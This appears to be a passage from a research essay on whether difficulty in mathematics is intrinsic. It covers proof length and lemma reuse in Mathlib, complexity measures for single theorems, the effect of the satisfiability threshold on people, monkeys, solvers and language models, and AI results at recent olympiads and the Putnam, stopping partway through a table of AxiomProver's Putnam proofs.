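Logicians represent the use of a lemma with the cut rule. If one derivation proves *A*, and another proves *C* with *A* as an assumption, the rule joins them into a proof of *C*. Gerhard Gentzen proved in the 1930s that the standard systems of first-order logic do not need this rule, because a mechanical procedure turns any proof with cuts into one without them.

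In the simplest case, the procedure replaces every use of a lemma with a copy of the lemma's proof. Suppose that one lemma has a one-line proof, and that each of 20 further lemmas uses the one before it twice. Expanding the proof of the last lemma produces 2^20 copies of that line, or over a million.

Removing lemmas that begin with "for all" can make proofs grow much faster. Richard Statman in 1979 and Vladimir Orevkov in 1982 showed that no fixed tower of exponentials, such as 2^(2^(2^*n*)), where *n* is the size of the original proof, bounds the size of the cut-free proof, which uses no lemmas. In a typical example, the axioms allow steps from any whole number to the next, and the theorem states that one can reach a certain gigantic number from zero. A proof without lemmas must include every step. With lemmas, one can prove that jumps of some size are possible from any number, use this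 to prove that exponentially larger jumps are possible, and reach the target after a few rounds.

*Don't Eliminate Cut* (George Boolos, 1984) describes an inference that can be proved in a few pages with lemmas. A proof without lemmas also exists, but it is too long to fit in the universe if written down. A reasoner that could not use lemmas would therefore fail to prove the inference, however good its search was.

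#### How much lemmas save in Mathlib

These are again worst cases, and two recent studies measured what happens in practice. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) examined intermediate claims inside individual Lean proofs. In Mathlib, 74 per cent of these claims support only one later step, so they organise the proof but do not shorten it. But some proofs contain hundreds of nested claims, and removing them would make the proofs 2^300 to 2^450 times larger.

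In *Compression is all you need*, Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) calculated how long some 463,000 definitions, lemmas and theorems across the library would each be if every reference to another entry were replaced with that entry's full content, down to Lean's basic vocabulary. The expanded length roughly doubles with each layer of dependence, and there are about 300 layers. The longest expansion, of a theorem in algebraic geometry, has about 10^104 basic terms. As written, entries are short at every depth, with a median length of roughly 50 to 120 tokens.

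A prover that starts with an empty library but can create lemmas would not need 10^104 steps to prove the algebraic geometry theorem, because it could rebuild the lemmas it needs and prove each of them once. The 10^104 figure applies to a prover that cannot name and reuse results. Even if Mathlib's entries averaged 500 tokens, the entire library would contain only about 230 million tokens. The hard part would be finding the right ones. The expanded length is also only an upper bound, since some theorems may have direct proofs that avoid most of the library.

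Aksenov and colleagues used a simple mathematical model to argue that good definitions cannot make every subject manageable. Let *f*(*s*) be the greatest length *r* such that every expression of length up to *r* can be written in at most *s* symbols when abbreviations are allowed. For whole numbers written as strings of ones, abbreviations for 10, 100, 1,000 and so on make *f* grow exponentially. For example, 999 needs nine hundreds, nine tens and nine ones, so 27 symbols replace 999. But when the order of symbols matters and they satisfy no further relations, *f* grows only in proportion to *s*, even if the number of abbreviations grows polynomially with length, because there are too many different strings.

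Mathlib behaves more like the whole numbers, so Aksenov and colleagues infer that human mathematics occupies a small, unusually compressible part of all formal mathematics. If they are right, much of the rest is intrinsically hard for any reasoner that can store only a moderate number of definitions. But the inference relies on a rough model, and the data come from Mathlib, whose contributors deliberately divide long arguments into short entries. Aksenov and colleagues acknowledge that Mathlib's layers reflect these contributors' choices rather than the best possible compression that their model assumes.

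#### A library that people chose

A gap in Mathlib is a real obstacle because it makes proofs longer or deeper, even though the gap exists partly for human reasons. Aksenov and colleagues add that mathematicians choose definitions partly to avoid overloading their memory. A reasoner with a larger memory might benefit from many more definitions than people would tolerate.

There is evidence that people have missed useful lemmas. *REFACTOR* (2024) describes a neural network that extracts theorems from existing proofs in Metamath, another library of formal mathematics. With 16 new theorems, the researchers shortened the proofs of 14,092 of the library's 27,220 theorems. Each new theorem saved about 2,000 proof nodes on average. *Generating Theorems by Generating Proof Structures* (2026) describes a method that finds lemmas without people choosing them. It generates a large set of proofs, stores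 each repeated part only once and keeps the formulas that compress the set most.

AI provers do not use lemmas as efficiently as Mathlib's contributors do. Aryal compiled 96 projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics and estimated how much shorter each proof could be if it proved every repeated piece once and reused it. The AI-written proofs achieved 31 per cent of the possible reduction, compared with 73 per cent in Mathlib. Among proofs that call no automated tactics, the figures were 55 and 86 per cent. Intermediate claims made 40 per cent of the AI-written proofs longer, compared with 13 per cent of those in Mathlib.

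Part of this gap must come from editing, because reviewers shorten Mathlib's proofs before accepting them. Still, a prover can evidently learn from human proofs without adopting the human practice of reusing lemmas. If it runs out of time because its lemmas are poor, the difficulty is specific to the prover rather than intrinsic to the theorem or inherited from humans.

### Measuring the hardness of a single problem

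Length, depth and missing abstractions interact, so it would help to have one number for the hardness of a given theorem. Leonid Levin proposed a promising candidate. His time-bounded complexity, written Kt, combines the length of a program with its running time. Applied to a theorem *T*, it becomes

hardness of *T* = the minimum of (length of *p* in bits + log₂ of the running time of *p*)

over all programs *p* that produce a valid proof when given *T*. Levin also described a universal search that runs all programs side by side and gives shorter ones more time. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024), which borrows the idea to study image recognition, notes that this search finds the simplest and cheapest programs first. A theorem of hardness 60 would take it on the order of 2^60, or about 10^18, steps.

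The measure gives a more sensible value for a long but routine proof than a count of symbols does. In 2016, computer scientists proved that however the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 are coloured with two colours, some three numbers of the same colour satisfy *a*² + *b*² = *c*². Their proof takes up over 200 terabytes, or 1.6 × 10^15 bits, but a general-purpose solver produced it in about four years of processor time. At a billion steps per second, that is roughly 2^57 steps, so the running time adds only 57 to the theorem's hardness. The rest of the hardness is the length of the solver and its instructions, which is negligible compared with the length of the proof.

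*Formal Framework for Quantum Advantage* (2025) gives a time-limited version of instance complexity. For a class of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a given statement is provable, the instance complexity of one question is the length of the shortest program that answers it correctly within the time limit and never answers any other question in the class wrongly. The program may reply "don't know" to the other questions. Without the ban on wrong answers, a program that always replied "yes" would make every provable statement look easy.

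A program can always satisfy these conditions by storing the question and its answer. *Kolmogorov complexity and instance complexity of recursively enumerable sets* therefore defines a hard instance as one for which no program is substantially shorter than one that stores a compressed copy of the question. This definition works for long questions, but a conjecture that fits on one line has low instance complexity however hard it is to prove, because storing one line and the word "yes" takes few bits. Levin's measure suits theorem proving better because it requires the program to produce the proof.

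Both measures depend on a reference machine, which sets the language programs are written in. Switching to another general-purpose machine changes a program's length by at most a constant, because one machine can run a simulator of the other. This constant hardly matters for an infinite family of problems, but it can determine whether a single theorem counts as hard. For example, the Riemann hypothesis would be trivial on a machine with a built-in instruction that prints a proof of it.

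Nobody would choose that machine, but reasonable choices also differ. The reference could be Lean with all of Mathlib installed or Lean with an empty library, and many theorems would rank differently under the two, for the same reasons that a prover's difficulties depend on its library.

The measures also take a very long time to compute. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) notes that brute force can calculate a string's Kt in exponential time. Researchers have proved that no efficient algorithm can calculate a randomised version of the measure, and they believe the same of Kt itself. So in practice, they must rely on upper bounds from the proofs and running times they have.

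### The argument that proof discovery is inherently difficult

Dean and Naibo argue from worst-case results that AI will not substantially reduce the difficulty of settling open mathematical questions. They assume that finding proofs is a central aim of mathematics, and that one can measure its difficulty by the complexity of deciding, in general, whether a statement is provable from given axioms. For the axioms mathematicians use, this problem has very high complexity, and computers that people can build cannot feasibly decide arbitrary instances of it. Dean and Naibo conclude that settling open questions is hard for computers for essentially the same reason that it is hard for people.

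For any consistent system that covers ordinary arithmetic and has axioms a computer can list, no program can correctly determine, for every statement, whether it is provable. Such a program would also solve the halting problem, which is determining whether an arbitrary computation ever stops. Restricting the language can make the problem decidable, but it is often still intractable, as in Presburger arithmetic.

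Dean and Naibo grant that the general problem measures the work of formalization as well as the discovery of ideas, but they argue that finding the first convincing informal argument is usually much harder than converting it into a formal proof.

Dean and Naibo take another objection more seriously, which is that mathematicians work on particular questions, and these may be easier than arbitrary ones. For example, testing whether a number is prime used to be hard in general, but there has long been a quick test for numbers of the form 2^*m* − 1. Dean and Naibo call for a theory of "natural case complexity", which would give more weight to the statements mathematicians are likely to consider. They know of no systematic attempt to develop one.

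Without such a theory, they turned to the record of automated mathematics. Besides cap sets and the two-colour theorem, they examined a 1996 computer proof about Boolean algebras. They argued that all three successes came from refined brute force and concerned statements that some number has a property a computer can check. If such a statement is true, trying 0, 1, 2 and so on will eventually confirm it. Many famous conjectures instead state that *every* number has some property, and checking numbers one by one can't confirm this because there are infinitely many. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a statement of this kind.

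Dean and Naibo returned to the argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)*, writing that the questions mathematicians have historically considered significant would remain difficult for automated systems. They conceded that nothing in principle ruled out an automated solution to one of the most famous problems being announced tomorrow.

### The solutions of 2026

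In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI published a proof, with a version in Lean, that solutions to the equations of fluid motion can develop a singularity in finite time. Quanta Magazine reported that 10,000 AI agents had found the proof. Levent Alpöge then found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's model Claude. The organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified both the statement and the proof within about a day, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

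Dean and Naibo's 2024 paper lists both problems among its examples of substantial open questions, so their forecast about such questions has failed. Other forecasters also misjudged the pace. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, they still expected a solution to the Riemann hypothesis in 2035 a week before the announcement.

Alpöge's account of the Riemann proof also counts against the explanation behind the forecast. Dean and Naibo contrasted brute force with the ways people have solved famous problems, such as analogy and methods from distant fields. The proof Alpöge describes resembles the human approach. It adapts an older method for a related problem and replaces one of its ingredients, which has no obvious counterpart among the whole numbers, with a construction from another area. Alpöge supplied the starting point and credits Claude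 with the later ideas. Describing any search for a formal proof as a search for a finite object that a computer can check would not defend the explanation, because that description applies equally to every proof people have found and so cannot separate brute force from insight.

The worst-case theorems are not in doubt. Ten thousand agents still cannot decide every statement of Presburger arithmetic in a feasible time. But a theorem about an infinite family of questions cannot, by itself, imply that a particular member is hard, because any single yes-or-no question is answered correctly by either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no". The step from arbitrary statements to the ones mathematicians care about therefore fails, and Dean and Naibo had already identified this step as the main gap in their argument.

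The two solutions do not establish how hard natural questions are on average, because failed attempts on other problems mostly go unreported. They also do not show that the Riemann hypothesis was difficult only for people. Even the compact proof runs to 76,000 lines, and a machine may have succeeded through a much larger search as well as better ideas. A logician commenting on Dean and Naibo's summary pointed out that inherent complexity gives no reason to think machines won't become substantially faster than people at finding proofs.

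### Which reasoners the claims cover

Which reasoners "any reasoner" covers depends on the result being used. The undecidability of provability applies to every machine that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can simulate, including all existing computers and neural networks. But this result concerns an unlimited supply of statements, and experiments test only a limited number.

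Claims about running time must be limited to a narrower class of machines. Complexity theorists call a kind of machine reasonable if a Turing machine can simulate it with at most a polynomial slowdown and a constant-factor increase in memory. This excludes hypothetical machines that can create new processors without limit. Dean and Naibo argue that machine-learning hardware stays within the class, because each chip performs only a fixed amount of work in parallel. Large teams of agents also stay within it. If 10,000 agents divide a blind search perfectly, they finish 10,000 times faster than one agent, but with 50 options per step they can search fewer than three steps deeper in the same time.

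Dean and Naibo leave open whether human thought obeys the same limits on computation as programs do. That question matters little for proof length, because neither a person nor a program can write down a proof of 10^100 symbols. If a theorem's shortest proof in some system is that long, they can only look for another system in which the proof is shorter, as people do when they prove the pigeonhole principle by counting.

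When a study compares formal provers with mathematicians, "any reasoner" can defensibly mean only any reasoner that must produce a proof in a stated system, starting from a stated library and within stated limits on time and computation. This class can include both a Lean prover and a mathematician working in Lean, but not a mathematician writing ordinary prose, who avoids the extra work of formalization and draws on education instead of the library.

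Even within this class of reasoners, the choice of library affects which difficulties count as intrinsic. If the reasoners start from today's Mathlib, the library's gaps count as intrinsic obstacles. If they start from bare axioms, nearly all of modern mathematics becomes hard for all of them.

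## Whether computational hardness predicts performance in people, monkeys and machines

Small combinatorial puzzles need no library of definitions, which makes it easier to judge what is hard for any reasoner. Researchers have given the same kinds of puzzle to people, monkeys and hand-written algorithms. None of these solvers learned from the others' answers, so any difficulty they share must have another source. The experiments did not include formal provers. The closest was a satisfiability solver, which in effect builds a resolution proof whenever it reports that a puzzle has no solution.

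### Constrainedness and the satisfiability threshold

A 3SAT puzzle asks whether some setting of true-or-false variables makes every clause in a list true. Each clause joins three variables, or their negations, with "or". For example:

(not *x*₃ or not *x*₄ or *x*₅) and (*x*₂ or *x*₃ or not *x*₄) and (not *x*₁ or *x*₂ or not *x*₃)

Making *x*₄ false satisfies the first two clauses and making *x*₂ true satisfies the third, so the answer is yes.

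The puzzle's constrainedness is its ratio of clauses to variables, here 3/5 or 0.6. Each clause rules out one in eight of the possible settings. Five variables have 32 settings, so *M* random clauses leave an average of

32 × (7/8)^*M*

solutions. This is 8.4 solutions at a ratio of 2, 1.3 at a ratio of 4.8 and 0.3 at a ratio of 7. Puzzles with a low ratio are usually easy because they have many solutions, and those with a high ratio because contradictions turn up quickly. Between them lies the satisfiability threshold, the ratio at which half of all random puzzles have a solution. It approaches about 4.267 as the number of variables grows. For five variables, Franco, Doroc and colleagues (2022), in *Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance*, put it at 4.8.

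Algorithms need the most search near the threshold. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, ran a standard solver on random puzzles with 75 variables, and the number of guesses it made peaked close to 4.26 clauses per variable. Typical-case complexity is the average difficulty of random puzzles at a given level of constrainedness, so it is also highest near the threshold. Researchers can estimate it without solving a puzzle, but individual puzzles can be easier or harder than the average.

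For individual puzzles, Franco and colleagues use instance complexity, which is unrelated to the program-length measure of the same name. It is the distance between what the puzzle demands and the best attainable result, and a smaller distance means a harder puzzle. In the yes-or-no form of the knapsack problem, for example, the task is to decide whether some subset of items reaches a target value without exceeding a weight limit. *Phase transition in the knapsack problem* (Yadav, Sardina and colleagues, 2018) uses four items with weights 2, 5, 8 and 4 and values 3, 2, 6 and 9. With a weight limit of 10, the best choice is the first and last items, worth 12. The four values add up to 20, so a target of 15 gives an instance complexity of (15 − 12)/20 = 0.15, and a target of 13 gives 0.05. The answer is no for both targets, but 13 is harder by this measure because it is closer to 12.

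### Accuracy and effort in people

Franco and colleagues recruited 24 people for 3SAT and 23 for the travelling-salesperson problem, which asks whether a route through every city on a map can stay within a given length. They compared the results with those of an earlier knapsack experiment. In the 3SAT task, clauses appeared as light bulbs and variables as switches, and a limit of 20 clicks per puzzle discouraged trial and error. Half the puzzles of each type were near the threshold.

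| Puzzle | Size | Puzzles per person | Time limit | Mean accuracy | Fall in the odds of a correct answer near the threshold | Variation in puzzles' accuracy explained by instance complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3SAT | 5 variables | 64 | 110 seconds | 0.87 | 4.9-fold | 17% |
| Travelling salesperson | 20 cities | 72 | 40 seconds | 0.85 | 8.2-fold | 74% |
| Knapsack | 6 items | 72 | 25 seconds | 0.83 | 3.8-fold | 47% |

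A fivefold fall in the odds would lower a person's accuracy from 95 per cent to about 79 per cent. People also spent longer on puzzles near the threshold, by about 15 per cent of the time limit in 3SAT (after adjusting for the number of clauses) and 12 per cent in the travelling-salesperson problem. In the knapsack task they could not choose how long to spend. In all three tasks, solvable puzzles were easier when they had more solutions.

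The poor result for instance complexity in 3SAT is partly due to how the measure is defined. Any satisfiable formula has an instance complexity of zero, because all its clauses can be true together. Every satisfiable formula therefore counts as maximally hard, including easy ones with many solutions. Franco and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate the effect of instance complexity in 3SAT from the effect of having a solution at all.

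Franco, Bossaerts and Murawski (2024), in *The neural dynamics associated with computational complexity*, repeated the knapsack task with 20 people in a brain scanner. Accuracy over 56 puzzles was 78%, and the odds of a correct answer were about a third as high near the threshold.

Yadav and colleagues gave random knapsack puzzles to two solvers built on different principles, one that prunes unpromising branches and one that learns from contradictions. Both were slowest in the same region near the threshold, where the average time people spent on knapsack puzzles also peaked.

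### The Sahni-*k* measure

Unlike typical-case complexity, the earlier measure of Sahni-*k* complexity assumes a particular method of solution. The greedy algorithm for the knapsack problem adds items in descending order of value per unit of weight, skipping any that no longer fit. The Sahni-*k* algorithm tries every starting set of *k* items and completes each one greedily. A puzzle's Sahni-*k* complexity is the smallest *k* for which the algorithm finds the best subset.

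In the four-item example with a weight limit of 10, the greedy algorithm takes the fourth item and then the first, which is the best choice, so *k* = 0. If the limit rises to 12, the algorithm also takes the second item, for a total value of 14. But the third and fourth items together weigh 12 and are worth 15. The algorithm finds this pair if it starts with the third item, so *k* = 1.

In *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, Murawski and Bossaerts (2016) gave 20 people two attempts at each of eight knapsack puzzles, with four minutes per attempt. People found the best subset in 37.4 per cent of attempts, compared with about 10 per cent expected from random search. The success rate ranged from 3 to 74 per cent across puzzles and fell as *k* rose. People tended to start with the items that had the highest value for their weight, as the greedy algorithm does.

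The experiment used eight puzzles, too few to separate *k* from other properties. People also did worse when values and weights were closely correlated, perhaps because the value-to-weight ratios were then hard to rank by mental arithmetic, which would be a human-specific difficulty.

The computational demands of a different algorithm, dynamic programming, did not predict people's success. Murawski and Bossaerts had expected this, because the algorithm needs about 109 bits of memory on their first puzzle, far more than human working memory can hold. An algorithm's demands are therefore a poor guide to human difficulty if people can't work in a similar way. Murawski (2026), in *Carsten Murawski's research overview*, concedes that assuming one algorithm was a shortcoming of the Sahni-*k* study. He also reports newer work in which properties linked to the running time of exact algorithms predict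 people's time and accuracy in finer detail than typical-case complexity does.

### Two macaques and 462 knapsack puzzles

Hong and Stauffer (2023), in *Computational complexity drives sustained deliberation*, taught two rhesus macaques a version of the knapsack problem. Each of 11 images stood for an amount of juice between 0.1 and 0.7 millilitres. On each trial a touchscreen showed five of the images for five seconds. The monkey received the total for the images it touched, but if the total exceeded 0.8 millilitres it got nothing and had to wait an extra four seconds. There are 462 ways to choose five images from 11, and each combination was one puzzle.

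Hong and Stauffer scored performance as the juice received divided by the maximum available. Both monkeys beat random choice on nearly every puzzle. They did well the first time they saw a puzzle and improved little with repetition, so they had not simply memorised the answers.

Performance fell as complexity rose. The correlation between performance and *k* was −0.40 for monkey G. For monkey B, performance had a correlation of −0.20 with *t*, a related measure from an algorithm that searches for combinations only among the larger items.

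These correlations are weak and account for only 16 per cent and 4 per cent of the variation in ranked performance (the squares of the correlations). They may still overstate how well the measures predict performance, because each is for the measure to which that animal was most sensitive, and because they use session averages, which smooth out differences between puzzles of equal complexity. Some of the weakness for monkey B is probably noise. When Hong and Stauffer replaced all the images, its performance on the same 462 puzzles correlated at only 0.25 with its earlier performance. For monkey G the figure was 0.70, so some puzzles were consistently harder for it than others, and *k* seems to explain only part of this.

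The two monkeys also approached the puzzles in similar ways. Some of their choices matched an algorithm that takes one item at a time, and others matched one that compares combinations of items. Across puzzles, the monkeys' shares of combination-type solutions correlated at 0.43.

### The case against inheritance as the only source

The kinds of puzzle that people find hard are also particularly hard for macaques and knapsack solvers, even though macaques have read no mathematics and imitating people is not what slows knapsack solvers. Inheritance therefore cannot be the only source of shared difficulty. In the linear model, both have λ = 0, and the covariance with human difficulty is still positive.

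People and macaques are both primates with limited working memory, so the monkey results alone cannot rule out that some of their shared difficulty is a primate weakness. That explanation does not extend to the solvers, which have no comparable memory limit, and the theory behind the threshold does not depend on assumptions about human memory. Together, this is strong evidence that shared difficulty can arise without inheritance, but it does not show how much of a prover's difficulty is inherited when it is trained on human proofs.

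It is also unclear how much agreement intrinsic hardness produces, because these studies compared each kind of solver with a measure of complexity and did not compare people with monkeys puzzle by puzzle. A rough estimate can start from the knapsack puzzles, where instance complexity explained 47 per cent of the variation in human accuracy, a correlation of about 0.69. If a single measure correlated at 0.69 with human performance and at 0.40 with a monkey's, and all other influences were independent, the human and monkey results would correlate at 0.69 × 0.40, or about 0.27. With monkey B's correlation of 0.20, the figure would be 0.14. A better measure of hardness might reveal more agreement, but the present ones account for only a modest amount.

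### Language models near the threshold

Language models learn from human text, so unlike the macaques, they are not independent of people. But tests on random satisfiability puzzles can show whether measures that predict the performance of algorithms and people also predict that of language models.

Computational hardness at first seemed to predict how well language models perform. *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on puzzles with up to 10 variables, some of them presented as choosing dishes to suit a group of diners. Near the threshold, the accuracy of four of the models fell to about 10 per cent, and, like people, they did better on puzzles with more solutions. The fifth, the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, was far more accurate, and the number of solutions made little difference to its performance.

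Zhang and colleagues found a different pattern when they gave 12 models, including GPT-5, puzzles with 75 variables. Most models declared nearly every puzzle satisfiable, so they were almost always right well below the threshold and almost always wrong well above it, with no special difficulty near the threshold. Differences in scoring may explain part of the disagreement. Hazra and colleagues' main test required a working solution whenever one existed, so models could not have scored points just by answering "satisfiable".

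*Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues, 2026) reports the same bias in Llama 3.3 70B, which answered "satisfiable" for 88.3 per cent of unsatisfiable puzzles. People in the 3SAT experiment were instead less accurate when a solution existed. The puzzles and formats differ too much for a close comparison, but the models' bias does not look like a copy of this human one.

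To prevent a model biased towards one answer from scoring well, Zhang and colleagues paired each unsatisfiable formula with a satisfiable one that differed by a single small edit, and gave credit only if the model classified both correctly. Answering "satisfiable" every time would give 50 per cent accuracy but no correct pairs. GPT-5 classified 79 per cent of pairs correctly when the formulas had 25 variables and 35 per cent when they had 50, although most of its runs at the larger size timed out. It still did well with 50 variables on 2SAT, which has two variables per clause and can be solved by a fast general algorithm. GPT-5's performance therefore depended on the type of problem, even though the most popular measure of hardness within 3SAT did not predict most models' errors.

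The newest of these studies, *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (Verma, 2026), separates a formula's hardness for solvers from its constrainedness. It uses Tseitin formulas, which describe a network whose links are each on or off. Some nodes must have an odd number of "on" links and the rest an even number. The formulas are unsatisfiable because the number of odd nodes is odd, which would make the sum of these counts over all nodes odd, but each "on" link is counted twice, once at each end, so the sum must be even. Resolution can prove this briefly if the network is shaped like a ladder, but every resolution proof is exponentially long if the network is an expander, a sparse network that cannot be split into large parts by cutting only a few links. The two kinds of formula have nearly the same ratio of clauses to variables.

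If this kind of hardness affected language models, they should have done better on the ladders. Llama 3.3 did better by 20 percentage points and Mistral Large 3 by 17, but Llama 4 did worse by 32. Across the three, the difference was 1.7 points, well within chance. The models were at or near their worst on dense random formulas, which were the easiest unsatisfiable ones for the solver. Verma also renamed the variables and shuffled the clauses in formulas for the pigeonhole principle. These changes cannot affect the length of the shortest resolution proof, but Llama 3.3's accuracy dropped from 100 to 6.7 per cent, while Llama 4's barely changed.

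Verma's result is a good reason not to assume that what is hard for a solver is hard for a language model, but the test was weaker than it may seem. For the solver, expanders were up to 51 times as hard as ladders, but only at about 60 variables. The models received formulas with 12 to 30 variables, and up to 24 variables the ratio was about 3.5. The models only had to give a verdict, so guesses and biases could hide an effect of that size.

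Tseitin formulas look harder when models have to write the proofs. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that they are difficult for both solvers and language models, and attributes this to the contradiction being spread over the whole network. Some proofs in that study failed because of problems such as stray prose or badly formatted comments, which reflect the difficulty of formalization.

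### From puzzles to proofs

The puzzles that people and monkeys attempted were tiny. Five true-or-false variables have 32 settings, six knapsack items have 64 subsets, and the monkeys' five images have 32 subsets. A computer can check all of these almost instantly. People fail on them because their time and memory are limited, though the structure of the puzzles helps determine which ones they fail on. These results therefore mix intrinsic hardness with human-specific difficulty.

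A yes-or-no task also lets people score by guessing. If participants guessed whenever they were stuck, an accuracy of 87 per cent would mean that they had solved only 74 per cent of the puzzles. Optimization tasks give partial credit. Murawski and Bossaerts' participants usually missed the best subset but reached 97.4 per cent of its value on average. Lean gives no credit for a guess or an incomplete proof.

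Proving a theorem is most like showing that a puzzle has *no* solution, because the proof must exclude every possible counterexample. A person can answer "no" without excluding every possibility. In the 2024 knapsack experiment, people were about equally accurate whether the answer was yes or no, although a "yes" is easy to verify and computer scientists believe that a "no" generally is not. Still, people seem to do part of what a proof requires. Instance complexity affected their accuracy even on puzzles without solutions, which would be unlikely if they were only trying settings at random. Franco and colleagues infer that people rule out whole groups of possibilities at once, for example by noticing a few clauses that cannot all be true.

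The share of variation left unexplained ranges from 26 per cent in the travelling-salesperson problem to 83 per cent in 3SAT. These tasks also do not test the difficulty of finding a missing lemma or definition, because every possible answer is available from the start and the solver only has to search among them.

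## Where provers and mathematicians have agreed and disagreed

Contest and research problems, unlike the puzzles, often require a solver to find a lemma, a construction or a definition. The public record of AI attempts on them is small and mixes formal provers with language models that write ordinary prose. In this record, AI systems and people sometimes agreed on which problems were hard, but some problems that were hard for one group were easy for the other.

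### The 2024 olympiad

AlphaProof, a formal prover from Google DeepMind, combines a pretrained language model with the learning algorithm behind the company's chess and Go programs. At the 2024 IMO, it proved three of the six problems in Lean, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). A companion program, AlphaGeometry 2, proved a fourth. AlphaProof's three included problem 6, the hardest of the contest, which only five of the 609 contestants solved. Neither program solved the two combinatorics problems.

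People found one of those two problems much harder than the other. Eight contestants fully solved problem 3, but about a third fully solved problem 5, which asks how few attempts guarantee that a snail can cross a grid containing hidden monsters. AlphaProof therefore solved a problem that more than 99 per cent of contestants did not, but failed on one that about a third of them solved. Expert ratings show the same reversal. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, rates olympiad problems in steps of five, with 5 for an easy problem and 50 for a "brutal" one. Epoch AI reports that AlphaProof solved a problem he rated 40 but failed on the snail problem, which he rated 35.

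The difficulty of formalization may explain part of this. Problem 6 gives equations that a function must satisfy, and a prover can apply equations repeatedly. AlphaProof's proof does so through a long series of cases, whereas a typical human solution first establishes general properties of the function. The snail problem is about strategies, so stating it in Lean requires defining what the snail knows after each attempt, and then defining a strategy as a rule that turns this knowledge into the next path. Google DeepMind's team reportedly needed more than a day to write the statement. But language models working in prose also did badly on the snail problem. A year later, Epoch AI found that no public model could solve it, and that one of the strongest failed all six attempts.

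The comparison also favors AlphaProof because it had more time. Contestants had nine hours for the whole contest, while the programs needed up to three days for some problems. People translated the statements into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof kept training on variations of a problem until it found a proof.

### Problem 6 in 2025

Chen rated the 2025 problems 5, 20, 25, 15, 15 and 50, and the leading systems solved all but the last. Epoch AI points out that this reveals little about the systems' limits, since any cut-off between 25 and 50 would have produced the same result. It is also weak evidence that the problems people find hardest are hardest for the systems, because a system that missed one problem at random would have a one-in-six chance of missing the hardest.

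Huang and Yang's *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) describes a procedure for drafting, checking and revising proofs written in prose. The procedure solved five of the six problems with each of three companies' models, so the score was not specific to one model. But testing more systems on the same problems adds little to the comparison with people, which still covers only six problems.

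The order of difficulty among the easier five problems was different for models than for people. Problem 1 was the easiest for people, yet no public model solved it in tests by MathArena, an independent testing site. In the same tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the problem rated 25. The unreleased models from Google and OpenAI eventually proved problem 1, but they used paragraphs of algebra for a step that takes one sentence in Chen's solution. These models wrote prose, so the demands of Lean cannot explain the trouble. Epoch AI attributes it to a lack of spatial intuition.

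The minimum number of tiles in Problem 6 is 2,112, which depends on 2,025 being a square number. A simple pattern misleadingly suggests 4,048, and a solver who settles on that answer will try to prove something false, whether in Lean or in prose. A solver who finds the right answer still has most of the proof to work out.

Some strong systems seem to have failed to solve the problem for a long time. In June 2026, Cheng's *MaxProof* reported a score of 35 out of 42 on the 2025 exam, the same total as five full solutions. Later successes would be hard to interpret because written solutions have been online since July 2025, and newer models may have learned from them.

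### The 2026 olympiad

At the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, the best systems no longer failed any of the problems that people failed. The Straits Times reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) that models from Huawei and Xiaohongshu received full marks, while only seven of the 666 contestants did. An investor reported full marks for four more systems, including Axiom's. According to Jurnalul's *Inteligența artificială a luat scor perfect la Olimpiada Internațională de Matematică* (2026), AI agents graded those four systems' solutions, while the olympiad's graders marked those from Huawei and Xiaohongshu.

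Formal methods also succeeded. *Magenta* (Leang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that solved all six problems. A small language model proposes a solution, other models translate it into Lean and try to prove it, and the errors guide the next attempt. The prover in *MechGeo* (2026) needed 569 lines of Lean and about 82 minutes for problem 2, a geometry question.

Weaker systems still failed where one would expect people to fail. Problems 3 and 6 are traditionally the olympiad's hardest. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, entered a system that works entirely in prose. The official graders gave it one point each on Problems 3 and 6 and full marks on the other four. Two failures placed at random among the six problems would fall on this pair one time in 15. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) likewise reports that none of the 18 runs with models below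 the frontier solved Problem 3, while Claude Fable 5, a stronger model, completed the exam paper.

This pattern fits a ranking of difficulty that people and machines partly share, with machines reaching higher in the ranking over time. We can't tell from it whether the ranking comes from logic or from human training data. Some failures also seem to depend on how a model was trained, not just on the problems. Moshkov and colleagues trained several versions of a single model and found that a second version could solve problems that the first could not, while doubling the first version's attempts added little.

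Moshkov and colleagues' automatic graders, one of them independent of the competition system, estimated the submission's score at about 32 points, while the official score was 30. The whole difference came from problems 3 and 6, where the graders credited flawed proofs. In a study that relied on such graders, errors like these would hide the failures that people are most likely to share.

### Twelve Putnam problems

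During the December 2025 Putnam exam, AxiomProver, a formal prover made up of several cooperating AI agents, proved eight of the 12 problems in Lean. It proved the other four in the following days. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* records what each proof required.

| Problem | Minutes | Tokens (millions) | Lines of Lean | Solved during the exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 110 | 7 | 652 | yes |
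| A2 | 185 | 6 | 556 | yes |
| A3 | 165 | 8 | 1,333 | yes |
| A4 | 107 | 8 | 960 | yes |
| A5 | 518 | 9.1 | 2,054 | no |
| A6 | 259 | 16 | 588 | no |
| B1 | 270 | 7 | 1,386 | yes |
| B2 | 65 | 2 | 417 | yes |
| B3 | 43 | 2.9 | 340 | yes |
| B4 | 112 | 0.25 | 1,061 | no |
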